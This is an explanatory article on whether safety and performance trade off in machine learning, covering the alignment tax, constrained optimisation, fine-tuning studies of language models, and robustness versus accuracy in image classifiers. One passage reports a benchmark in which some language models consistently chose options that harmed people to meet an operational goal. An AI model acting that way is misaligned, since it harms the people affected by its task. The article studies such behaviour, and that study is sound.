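# Whether safety and performance trade off in machine learning, and how the answer depends on datasets and algorithms

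## What it means for safety and performance to trade off

In machine learning, developers build computer systems by fitting them to examples, rather than by writing out rules as in older software. They judge a system by how well it does its task, such as how many photographs it labels correctly or how many mathematics problems it solves. They also want it to avoid causing harm. Many people in the field believe that these two aims conflict, so that any gain in safety reduces performance.

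Engineers in other fields are familiar with trade-offs between safety and performance. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, point out that even a simple controller for an industrial plant performs worse on average if its designer makes it robust to the worst disturbances. It is less obvious whether machine learning systems must also lose performance to become safer. Much depends on what a researcher measures, and on whether a loss comes from the task itself or only from the particular data and training method used.

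### Performance, and what counts as safety

Performance, or capability, is how well a system does the task researchers score it on. Researchers usually reduce it to one number, such as accuracy on a test set or the share of tasks completed. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) criticises the habit of measuring only accuracy, and lists transparency, robustness, security and computational performance among the other qualities that matter.

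Safety is harder to define. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) drew on a definition from the wider engineering literature, and *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) developed it in full. Under this definition, safety means minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity passes some threshold, so a wrong medical treatment may well be a safety issue, but a poor film recommendation is not. Risk is the expected cost of outcomes whose probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty is not knowing the probabilities.

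Ordinary training deals with only part of that. Given $m$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$, it looks for the function $h$ with the smallest average error:

$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

where $L$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. A low average lowers risk if the examples resemble the world in which the system will run. They may not, or they may leave rare situations out altogether, and the formula has no term for either possibility. Varshney therefore separated applications in which minimising average error is enough from those in which safety matters and it is not.

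Experiments usually measure a safety property rather than safety in this full sense. A safety property is a particular behaviour that is supposed to limit harm, such as refusing harmful requests or still giving the right answer when somebody has tampered with the input. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) reserves the word "safety" for whole systems, and notes that machine learning researchers often use it loosely for a model's resistance to adversaries. The difference matters when interpreting results. If a model refuses 95% of a list of known harmful requests, its developers have learned something about the risk from requests on that list, but very little about the risk from requests that nobody thought to include.

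### How developers train a language model

Most of the recent evidence concerns language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the weights so that the model assigns high probability to each next token in a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it is not yet a reliable assistant.

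*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model further on example answers, raising the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that a weakness of SFT is that it treats one reference answer as the only correct one, although many others might be just as good.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and scores the attempts. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses a program instead of a learned model to score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, which works for mathematics and code. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language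 Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) credits DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its working before it answers, with demonstrating how effective such rewards are.

Reinforcement learning can carry a model a long way from where it began, so developers often add a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Cho and colleagues write the objective of RLVR as

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x, Y)] - \beta \cdot D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

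Here $f$ is the reward for answer $Y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{ref}$ is the starting model. The divergence is zero when both models assign the same probabilities to their outputs and grows as those probabilities differ more. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes divergence. If the starting model answers a question with two possible answers correctly half the time, the best policy without a penalty always gives the correct answer. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the best policy gives the correct answer about 88% of the time, and with $\beta$ at 2 only 62%, because any further increase would add more penalty than reward. The penalty applies only to the prompts used in training, so any protection for behaviour on other prompts is indirect.

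People often use one name for two different losses, which depend on the order of the training stages. When a developer trains a capable model to behave as intended, the model may lose some performance, which is called the *alignment tax*. (If safety training lowers a reasoning model's accuracy on reasoning tasks, the loss is usually called the *safety tax*.) When a customer fine-tunes a finished model on, say, programming tasks, the model may instead lose some safety. Anwar and colleagues avoid the phrase "alignment tax", partly because it suggests that accepting a loss in performance guarantees alignment.

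### Three models on two measures

Suppose a laboratory has three models and scores each on a task and on a set of harmful requests. The figures are invented.

| Model | Task accuracy | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% |
| B | 74% | 90% |
| C | 72% | 85% |

On a chart with accuracy along the bottom and refusals up the side, C sits below and to the left of B. Moving from C to B improves both measures, which makes it a *Pareto improvement*, and someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose C. Choosing between A and B involves a trade-off, since A is more accurate and B refuses more. A and B make up the *Pareto frontier*, the set of results at which one measure cannot improve without the other getting worse.

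Now the laboratory retrains A on different data and gets a model D with 81% accuracy and 92% refusals. D beats all three earlier models. The trade-off between A and B was therefore *contingent*, meaning that it depended on the data or training method. An *inherent* trade-off would remain for every possible dataset and algorithm, because the goals conflict in the task itself. D shows that the loss from A to B was avoidable, but there could still be an inherent trade-off at some higher level, say between 95% and 99% accuracy. One model like D is enough to show that a loss was contingent, but failed attempts to build one, however many, don't establish that the loss is inherent. That takes a proof, whose assumptions can then be disputed.

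### What exactly is the comparison?

A downward-sloping line on a safety–performance chart can come from quite different exercises.

A researcher may keep one method and vary a setting that balances safety against performance, which moves the model along that method's frontier. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on task data with an added penalty for losing its earlier alignment, and varied the strength of the penalty from 0.1 to 0.9. Stronger penalties preserved more of the alignment but made the model worse at the task. Some trade-off between settings is close to guaranteed, since a developer who found one that was better on both counts would use it and discard the rest.

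*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more persistent trade-off in agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Across all the training configurations, safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). Optimising for both at once only produced another point on that line. Better combinations were possible, but these training methods did not find them. The training data included models that scored highly on both measures, often through the simple strategy of gathering information with the tools and then offering the user clear options without acting.

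Changing the method or the data can shift the frontier between safety and performance, showing that a trade-off depended on the earlier choice. For example, Anwar and colleagues cite Constitutional AI, in which a model's feedback comes from an AI applying written principles, as a Pareto improvement over standard RLHF on its developers' own measures of performance and safety.

*ManagerBench* (2025) compares how different models act when an operational goal conflicts with avoiding harm to people. GPT-4o and the Qwen models consistently chose the harmful option to reach the goal, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harm and became much less effective. Because these models came from several companies and differed in size, data and training, the comparison shows where each company ended up, but not how much performance it would lose by making its own model slightly safer.

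The same safety method can reduce ability by very different amounts in different models. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports results for one mitigation on several reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B gave about 41% fewer unsafe answers and lost 1.8 points of average accuracy on three tests of general ability. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero also became much safer but lost considerably more ability.

### The argument from constraints

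The simplest case for an unavoidable opposition needs no experiments at all. It goes like this:

1. A safety requirement is a condition that an acceptable model must meet.
2. Imposing the condition removes some models from the developer's choice and adds none.
3. With or without the condition, the developer takes the best-performing model available.
4. The best member of a part cannot be better than the best member of the whole.

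So the safe model performs at most as well as the unrestricted one. In symbols, with $\Theta$ for the set of possible models, $P$ for performance, $S$ for safety and $s$ for the required level,

$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta,\; S(\theta) \ge s} P(\theta) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta} P(\theta)$$

In part of their analysis, Chen and colleagues minimise the error on the task subject to a cap on the error on safety data. Among the invented models A, B and C, requiring a model to refuse at least 85% of harmful requests excludes A and lowers the best available accuracy from 80% to 74%.

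The inequality is correct. Getting from it to "safety costs performance" is another matter, and there are four places where the step can fail.

**The constraint may not bind.** The inequality is "at most", so the two sides can be equal. If the rule requires only 65% refusals, A passes and no performance is lost. In some of the test environments in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the behaviour that earns the most reward is already safe. There, a learner under formal safety constraints did about as well as the unconstrained baseline, sometimes better, and committed no safety violations during training. In the other environments, the most rewarding behaviour is unsafe, as it might be for a vehicle whose reward puts too much weight on battery efficiency and too little on a pedestrian's life. A constraint has to reduce reward in that case, though the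 lost reward may not be worth having.

**Real training does not reach the optimum.** The inequality compares two perfect searches, so if a constrained learner beats an unconstrained one, the unconstrained learner had not found its best policy. Something similar happens with language models. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, with SafeLoRA, a variant meant to preserve safety. On two Llama models, SafeLoRA improved safety and lowered capability for all four training datasets, as the inequality would suggest. On Qwen models trained on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, it broadly improved both. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and a science dataset, both got worse. A perfect search could not have produced either of the Qwen results. One plausible reason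 for the gains is that training minimizes error on the training examples while the test uses new ones, so a restriction may help by keeping the model from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

**The performance measure may already include safety.** If a customer-service model's score drops whenever it insults someone, training it not to insult people raises its performance. The forum post *Alignment and capabilities* argues that if "capabilities" covers anything that makes an AI more useful or desirable, alignment research is by definition a very small part of capabilities research. The measure can also leave out benefits of safety. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend using models that people can interpret and removing input features that have no causal link to the outcome. They concede that accuracy might fall "when measured through standard metrics", which draw the test data from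 the same source as the training data. If conditions later change, the restricted model may be more accurate.

**The two goals may concern different inputs.** A model can refuse to help with a crime and still solve an equation, since nobody asks for both in the same sentence. Chen and colleagues give this a precise form. Let $G_f$ be the shortfall in capability that remains after fine-tuning with a safety penalty of strength $\lambda$. Under their assumptions,

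$$G_f \;\le\; \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both datasets}} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{KL}\big(\hat{\mu}(x) \,|\, \mu_f(x)\big)$$

The sum runs only over prompts $x$ that occur in both the safety data and the task data. Each contributes according to how common it is in the safety data, $\hat{D}(x)$, and how far the answer wanted for safety, $\hat{\mu}(x)$, differs from the answer wanted for the task, $\mu_f(x)$. If the datasets share no prompts, the shortfall is zero however strong the penalty, which is odd given that the paper's title calls the trade-off fundamental. I would not rely too heavily on this result in practice, because the theorem assumes a model that can produce the desired output for every prompt, and in a real network learning the answer to one prompt can change the answer to another.

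Sometimes a harmless request and a harmful one use exactly the same words. A person who asks how a coworker might try to upset them may be a target preparing a defence or an aggressor collecting ideas. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models such situations as a game between a defender and an attacker, each with limited computing power, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An AI gives advice that both can read. The paper proves that three conditions cannot hold together: the defender always learns enough to work out her best strategy, the attacker at least sometimes fails to learn enough to work out his, and the AI cannot tell who receives the advice. The proof uses the fact that, in nearly all games of this type, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, even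 though finding it from scratch is hard.

That theorem applies to any training data or algorithm while its assumptions hold, so it comes close to an inherent trade-off. But the assumptions can be changed. A provider can vet its users, or the AI can ask follow-up questions that a genuine target would find easier to answer. "Always enough for the best strategy" is also a demanding standard of helpfulness. In a related model, where the players lack information rather than computing power, Mattsson and colleagues construct a game with four equally likely states of the world. In two of the states, knowing the state helps only the defender, and in the other two it helps only the attacker. An AI that always reveals the state leaves the defender's average payoff at 1/2, the same as with no advice. If it reveals only the two states that help her, her payoff rises to 3/4, and the attacker gains nothing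 from the advice.

### Who has claimed an inherent opposition, and who has denied it

In *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) claimed that for two-way classifiers of equal complexity, the trade-off between accuracy and sensitivity to tampering depends only on the statistics of the data. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that fine-tuning for capability "inevitably compromises safety", and Mattsson and colleagues published their theorem in 2026. By contrast, AE Studio argued in its 2024 post *The case for a negative alignment tax* that safe AI need not carry a significant alignment tax, although a reader replied that checking an action's ethical consequences always takes a little extra time. Cho and colleagues disputed in 2025 that the trade-off is inevitable in fine-tuning. The oldest version of the dispute is about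 image classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues published a theorem of unavoidable conflict in 2019, and Yang and colleagues answered in 2020 that real image datasets do not force such a conflict.

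## Robustness and accuracy in image classifiers

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "horse" or "truck". More than a decade ago, researchers found they could make an accurate classifier give a wrong label, often with high confidence, by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Such a change is called an *adversarial perturbation*. It becomes a safety problem when someone stands to gain from the mistake, for example by getting a banned picture past a content filter. The safety property here is *robustness*, meaning the classifier keeps giving the right label however an adversary alters the picture within some small limit.

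Researchers usually let the adversary raise or lower each pixel value by at most some amount $\varepsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, $\varepsilon$ is usually 8/255, or about 0.031. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test pictures that the classifier labels correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it labels correctly when an adversary may alter each picture within the limit. The adversary may also leave a picture alone, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Researchers cannot try every possible alteration, so they estimate robust accuracy with standard attacks, and a better attack may later lower the estimate.

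### Adversarial training

Ordinary training produces almost no robustness. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. It correctly labelled 93.8% of the unaltered test images and 0.0% of the attacked ones.

The main remedy is *adversarial training*. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training pictures, adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each picture:

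$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its label and $\delta$ for the alteration, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The training program searches for an alteration on which the current network does badly, adjusts the weights so that the network does better on it, and then repeats the search with the new weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that because of this searching, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

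Adversarial training raised the robust accuracy of Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 43.5% but lowered its clean accuracy to 83.5%. They found no such loss on MNIST, a set of black-and-white handwritten digits. The larger of their two MNIST networks had 99.5% clean and 86.0% robust accuracy after ordinary training. Those figures rose to 99.6% and 98.7% with TRADES, a version of adversarial training that adds an adjustable penalty for giving different outputs for an image and its altered copies.

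The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is puzzling, because training on altered copies usually helps. Developers often add flipped or slightly rotated pictures to their training data so that the network learns to ignore such changes, and adversarial training looks like a more thorough form of the same practice. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy only with small training sets, especially those from MNIST. As they added more pictures, the robust networks fell behind ordinary ones in clean accuracy.

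### A task with an unavoidable conflict

Tsipras and colleagues suspected that the task itself might be responsible, and they constructed an artificial task in which they could prove it. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ numbers called features:

- One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise.
- Each of the $d$ weak features is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

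When $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time. A single weak feature is nearly useless because its sign matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. The most accurate classifiers therefore rely heavily on the weak features.

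An adversary who can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is twice $\eta$, can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The weak features then look exactly as if they came from the opposite class, and a classifier that averages them is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$ before the attack, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy, both clean and robust.

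No cleverer classifier can reach 99% on both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, then against this adversary

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$ the right-hand side is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. Counting examples shows why. Among 10,000 untouched examples, the strong feature points to the wrong label in about 500, while the weak features nearly always point to the right one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies at most 100 of the 10,000, so it can follow the strong feature in at most 100 of those 500 cases, or 20%.

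Suppose the adversary then reverses the weak features of an example whose strong feature is correct. The result looks just like one of the 500, so the classifier again follows the strong feature at most 20% of the time. Such examples make up 95% of the total, so the classifier gets at most 20% of 95%, or 19%, of all examples right this way. The remaining 5% cannot raise that maximum. Under attack, all their features point the wrong way, and a classifier that got them right would have to make mistakes on unaltered examples, which would count toward the same limit of 100.

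At 96% clean accuracy the ceiling on robust accuracy rises to 76%, and at 95% it reaches 95%. Lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% therefore raises the ceiling by 76 points. More data cannot change this, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with complete knowledge of the distribution. The trade-off is inherent in this task because requiring robustness rules out the most accurate classifiers.

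The training method still determines whether a developer gets higher clean accuracy or higher robustness. For a standard type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training leads to over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, whereas adversarial training leads to $p$ on both. They found a similar pattern in real data. As they let linear classifiers on MNIST use more of the weakly informative pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. However, linear classifiers are very limited, and the deeper networks of Yang and colleagues became robust on MNIST without losing clean accuracy.

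### Do photographs pose the same conflict?

Yang and colleagues tried to settle the matter by measuring how far apart pictures of different classes are. They call a set of classes *r-separated* if any two examples with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, the same measure used for the adversary's limit. They then measured the distance from every training and test picture to the nearest training picture of another class.

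| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes, training pictures | Smallest distance, test to training pictures | Adversary's limit $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

Restricted ImageNet is a selection of classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the researchers first removed a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. On all four datasets, the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ is the adversary's limit. On CIFAR-10, the distance between classes is 0.212, and half of that distance is $r = 0.106$, which is more than three times $\varepsilon$.

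If classes are $r$-separated, a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, and Yang and colleagues wrote one down. Let $X^{(i)}$ be the set of all pictures in class $i$. For a new picture $x$, the classifier computes the distance to the nearest member of each class and picks the class with the smallest:

$$f(x)_i = \frac{1}{r}\,\text{dist}\big(x, X^{(i)}\big), \qquad g(x) = \arg\min_i f(x)_i$$

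An unaltered picture of a horse belongs to the set of horses, so its distance is zero to that set and at least 0.212 to every other class. If an adversary moves it by 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from the horses and at least $0.212 - 0.031 = 0.181$ from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. The same holds for every picture in every class, so clean and robust accuracy are both 100%. The proof works because each score $f(x)_i$ is *locally Lipschitz*, meaning that it changes by at most $1/r$ times the distance the picture moves. In the group's experiments, the more robust networks generally also had smoother scores.

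On this basis, Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They noted that Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task is not $r$-separated, because normal distributions extend indefinitely and so the two classes overlap. The bound for that task also applies only to an adversary who can move features by at least $2\eta$, which is enough to reverse which class the weak features indicate.

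This reply has two difficulties. First, the classifier in the proof needs every picture of a horse that could ever turn up, but a real learner has only a finite sample. A new horse may be far from all the horses in the training set, and the table does not show that it is closer to them than to some deer. So such a classifier can exist even if no training method can find it from the available data. Second, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, their measurements cover only the pictures in the datasets and do not guarantee perfect results on the wider population of pictures.

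The measured distances are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a gap between classes in a sample doesn't establish a gap between the classes themselves. The artificial task would pass the same test. If we drew 50,000 examples from it, using the values above, the closest pair with opposite labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, because any two examples differ in 10,000 random features and at least one of those differences is nearly always large. This distance is over sixty times the adversary's limit of 0.06, yet no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on this task.

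Human performance is a better reason for optimism that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue that people are such classifiers, because they give the same correct answer before and after an alteration too small for them to notice. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument. But people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, robustness could still conflict with the last few points of accuracy.

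### How much data robustness requires

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 works on the images the network was trained on. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network had about 93% robust accuracy on training images, fifty percentage points higher than on test images. Its clean accuracy also fell, from 99.8% on training images to 83.5% on test images, while the ordinary network's fell by only about six points. Much of the problem is therefore that robustness does not generalize to new images.

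Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already explained how this can happen. They studied a task with two classes whose examples scatter around two opposite points in a space of $d$ dimensions. They set the scatter so that a learner can reach 99% clean accuracy after seeing a single example. Robustness takes far more. If the number of examples $n$ satisfies

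$$n \;\le\; c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

where $c$ is a constant, then the robust accuracy of any learning algorithm is close to 50% at best, no better than always giving the same answer. About $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to another constant, are enough to solve the task robustly. With $\varepsilon$ fixed, the requirement grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions, and a picture has one dimension for every pixel value.

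The argument is that a few examples give the learner only a little information about the position of each class along each dimension. Combined across thousands of dimensions, this information is enough for an accurate guess, but an adversary who has seen the same examples can cancel it with a small shift in each dimension. Anyone who knows only those examples then cannot tell the two classes apart, and neither more computing power nor a better algorithm can help, because the information is missing. With enough data the conflict goes away, so the trade-off depends on the dataset. *Kernels, Data & Physics*, a set of lecture notes from 2023, reports that robust models also need more parameters.

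How much extra data robustness requires also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second task where every feature is either $+1$ or $-1$, much as most pixels in MNIST are either black or white. Here a classifier can round each feature to the nearer of the two values, which undoes any change smaller than 1. A single example is then enough for robust accuracy too. When the researchers added this rounding step to a network for MNIST, the network needed far fewer training images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, the same step made no significant difference. This helps explain why robustness is so easy to achieve on MNIST.

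These results concern the data needed for robustness, but they don't explain why adversarial training should make a network less accurate on unaltered pictures. Raghunathan and colleagues showed that extra training examples can reduce accuracy even when their labels are correct. Suppose the true answer is a weighted sum of three quantities, with weights $(1, 0, 1)$, and the learner always picks the smallest weights that fit its data. From the example $(0, 0, 1)$, it learns that the third weight is 1 and sets the others to zero. From an extra example, $(1, 1, 0)$, it learns only that the first two weights add up to 1, so it now chooses $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. This halves the error in the first weight, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by 0.5. If the first quantity has a variance of 1 across new examples and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to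 2.75.

Adversarial training similarly makes a network fit many altered copies of a few pictures, and the way it generalizes to other pictures may then cause errors. In the three-weight example, the problem disappears when the data cover every direction. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the loss of clean accuracy shrank as the training set grew, and they suggested that it might vanish with unlimited data. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that robust networks fall behind as data are added, but the two trends may occur at different dataset sizes. In a simple model that Min and colleagues analysed in 2020, the loss of accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero if the perturbations are small. The loss remains if they are large enough to change the true label.

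### Pictures without labels

Labelled pictures are expensive, so several groups tried adding unlabelled ones. In *robust self-training*, a developer trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures, uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled ones, then runs adversarial training on both sets. The guessed labels keep the robust network's answers close to the ordinary network's across a much wider range of pictures. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that with 500,000 unlabelled pictures, this method beat the best robust CIFAR-10 models of the time on both clean and robust accuracy.

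Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training removes the trade-off when the three-weight problem is extended to any number of weights and unlabelled data is unlimited. The resulting model is at least as accurate on untouched inputs as one trained in the ordinary way, and altering the inputs does not increase its error. Raghunathan and colleagues then measured accuracy on untouched and altered images from CIFAR-10, using the same number of unlabelled pictures.

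| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled pictures | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra pictures improved both measures for both robust methods, so part of the original drop in accuracy depended on the data. They also raised the ordinary network's accuracy to 96.4%, which is the fair baseline for robust networks trained on the same data. Adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points from that baseline, compared with 7.9 points without the extra pictures.

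Whether training for robustness lowers clean accuracy depends heavily on how the images are altered. Raghunathan and colleagues tested rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts of the whole picture, and found no loss of clean accuracy. Ordinary training gave 94.6% clean accuracy and 0.2% robust accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised these to 95.0% and 73.9%, and robust self-training raised them further, to 95.8% and 75.1%.

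Better training methods recover some of the lost accuracy without new images. Yang and colleagues added *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one of them. On SVHN, dropout raised one robust method's clean accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2% and its robust accuracy from 51.4% to 55.2%. The ordinary network with dropout had 96.7% clean accuracy. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where dropout slightly lowered the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training.

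### Hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures

Developers have since moved from unlabelled photographs to synthetic images, which generative models can produce in almost any quantity. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a large network on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic, and reached 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The previous best robust accuracy was 71.1%, and in 2018 Schmidt and colleagues described their own 47% as the best published figure. A network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7% robust and 93.3% clean accuracy, so the extra data need not be photographs.

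To find out how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of combinations of network and dataset and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

$L$ is the loss, which combines errors on untouched and attacked pictures. $N$ is the number of network parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are estimated constants. $B'$ and $E'$ depend on how closely the synthetic pictures resemble real ones. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E'$ remains. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

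The ceiling was extrapolated far beyond the experiments and could be an artefact of the formula, so the researchers compared it with human accuracy. Three of them labelled the 2,629 pictures that their best network had misclassified out of 10,000 attacked test pictures. On average, their accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled all the other pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked set would have been about 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

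Some of the altered pictures no longer showed what their labels said. Bartoldson and colleagues used the answers of the three people and the language model GPT-4 to class 727 of the 2,629 as invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the alteration had made the picture look clearly like a different class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three people from the research team are a very small sample, and they saw pictures altered to fool a network rather than to fool them. Still, these pictures undermine the assumption that alterations within the usual limit never change what a person sees. If an altered deer looks like a bird, a classifier that labels it "deer" may well mislabel a real bird that looks much the same. For a minority of pictures, the choice of $\varepsilon$ may therefore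 create a small inherent conflict between robustness and accuracy that no amount of data would remove.

Training on very large datasets of ordinary photographs also improves robustness somewhat, even without adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They tested visible alterations, such as partial masks and changes of artistic style, so their results provide little evidence about tiny perturbations. Attacks succeeded about 3 percentage points less often with ten times more training data, and about 13 points less often with a model ten times larger. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures cannot fully separate the effects of data and model size. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected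 datasets did better than models trained on much larger ones.

### The cost in published models

Most papers on robustness compare a new robust network with older robust networks but don't report how an ordinary network of the same design performs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same set of attacks. Its main result is the gap in clean accuracy between each robust model and an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. The comparison covers models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes), and ImageNet (with a thousand classes).

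| Dataset and adversary | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to matched ordinary models | Gap with exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, weaker adversary | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
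| ImageNet, $\varepsilon$ = 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

The weaker adversary on CIFAR-10 is limited in the total size of its change to an image, rather than in how much it can change each pixel value. Robustness to it reduces accuracy by less than half as much as robustness to the stronger adversary. Some of the paper's captions contradict these numbers, but the tables and the main text agree.

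For 94 of the 184 matched models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture and used a related architecture instead. This seems to have introduced an error on CIFAR-100. Bunzel lists the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.1% clean accuracy, as 20.2 points below its match. The match would then score 95.3%, which is exactly the figure Bunzel gives for the substitute architecture on CIFAR-10. Another network of the same family scores 80.8% on CIFAR-100. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too large. The average of 14.0 points from exact matches is a safer estimate, though it covers only ten models.

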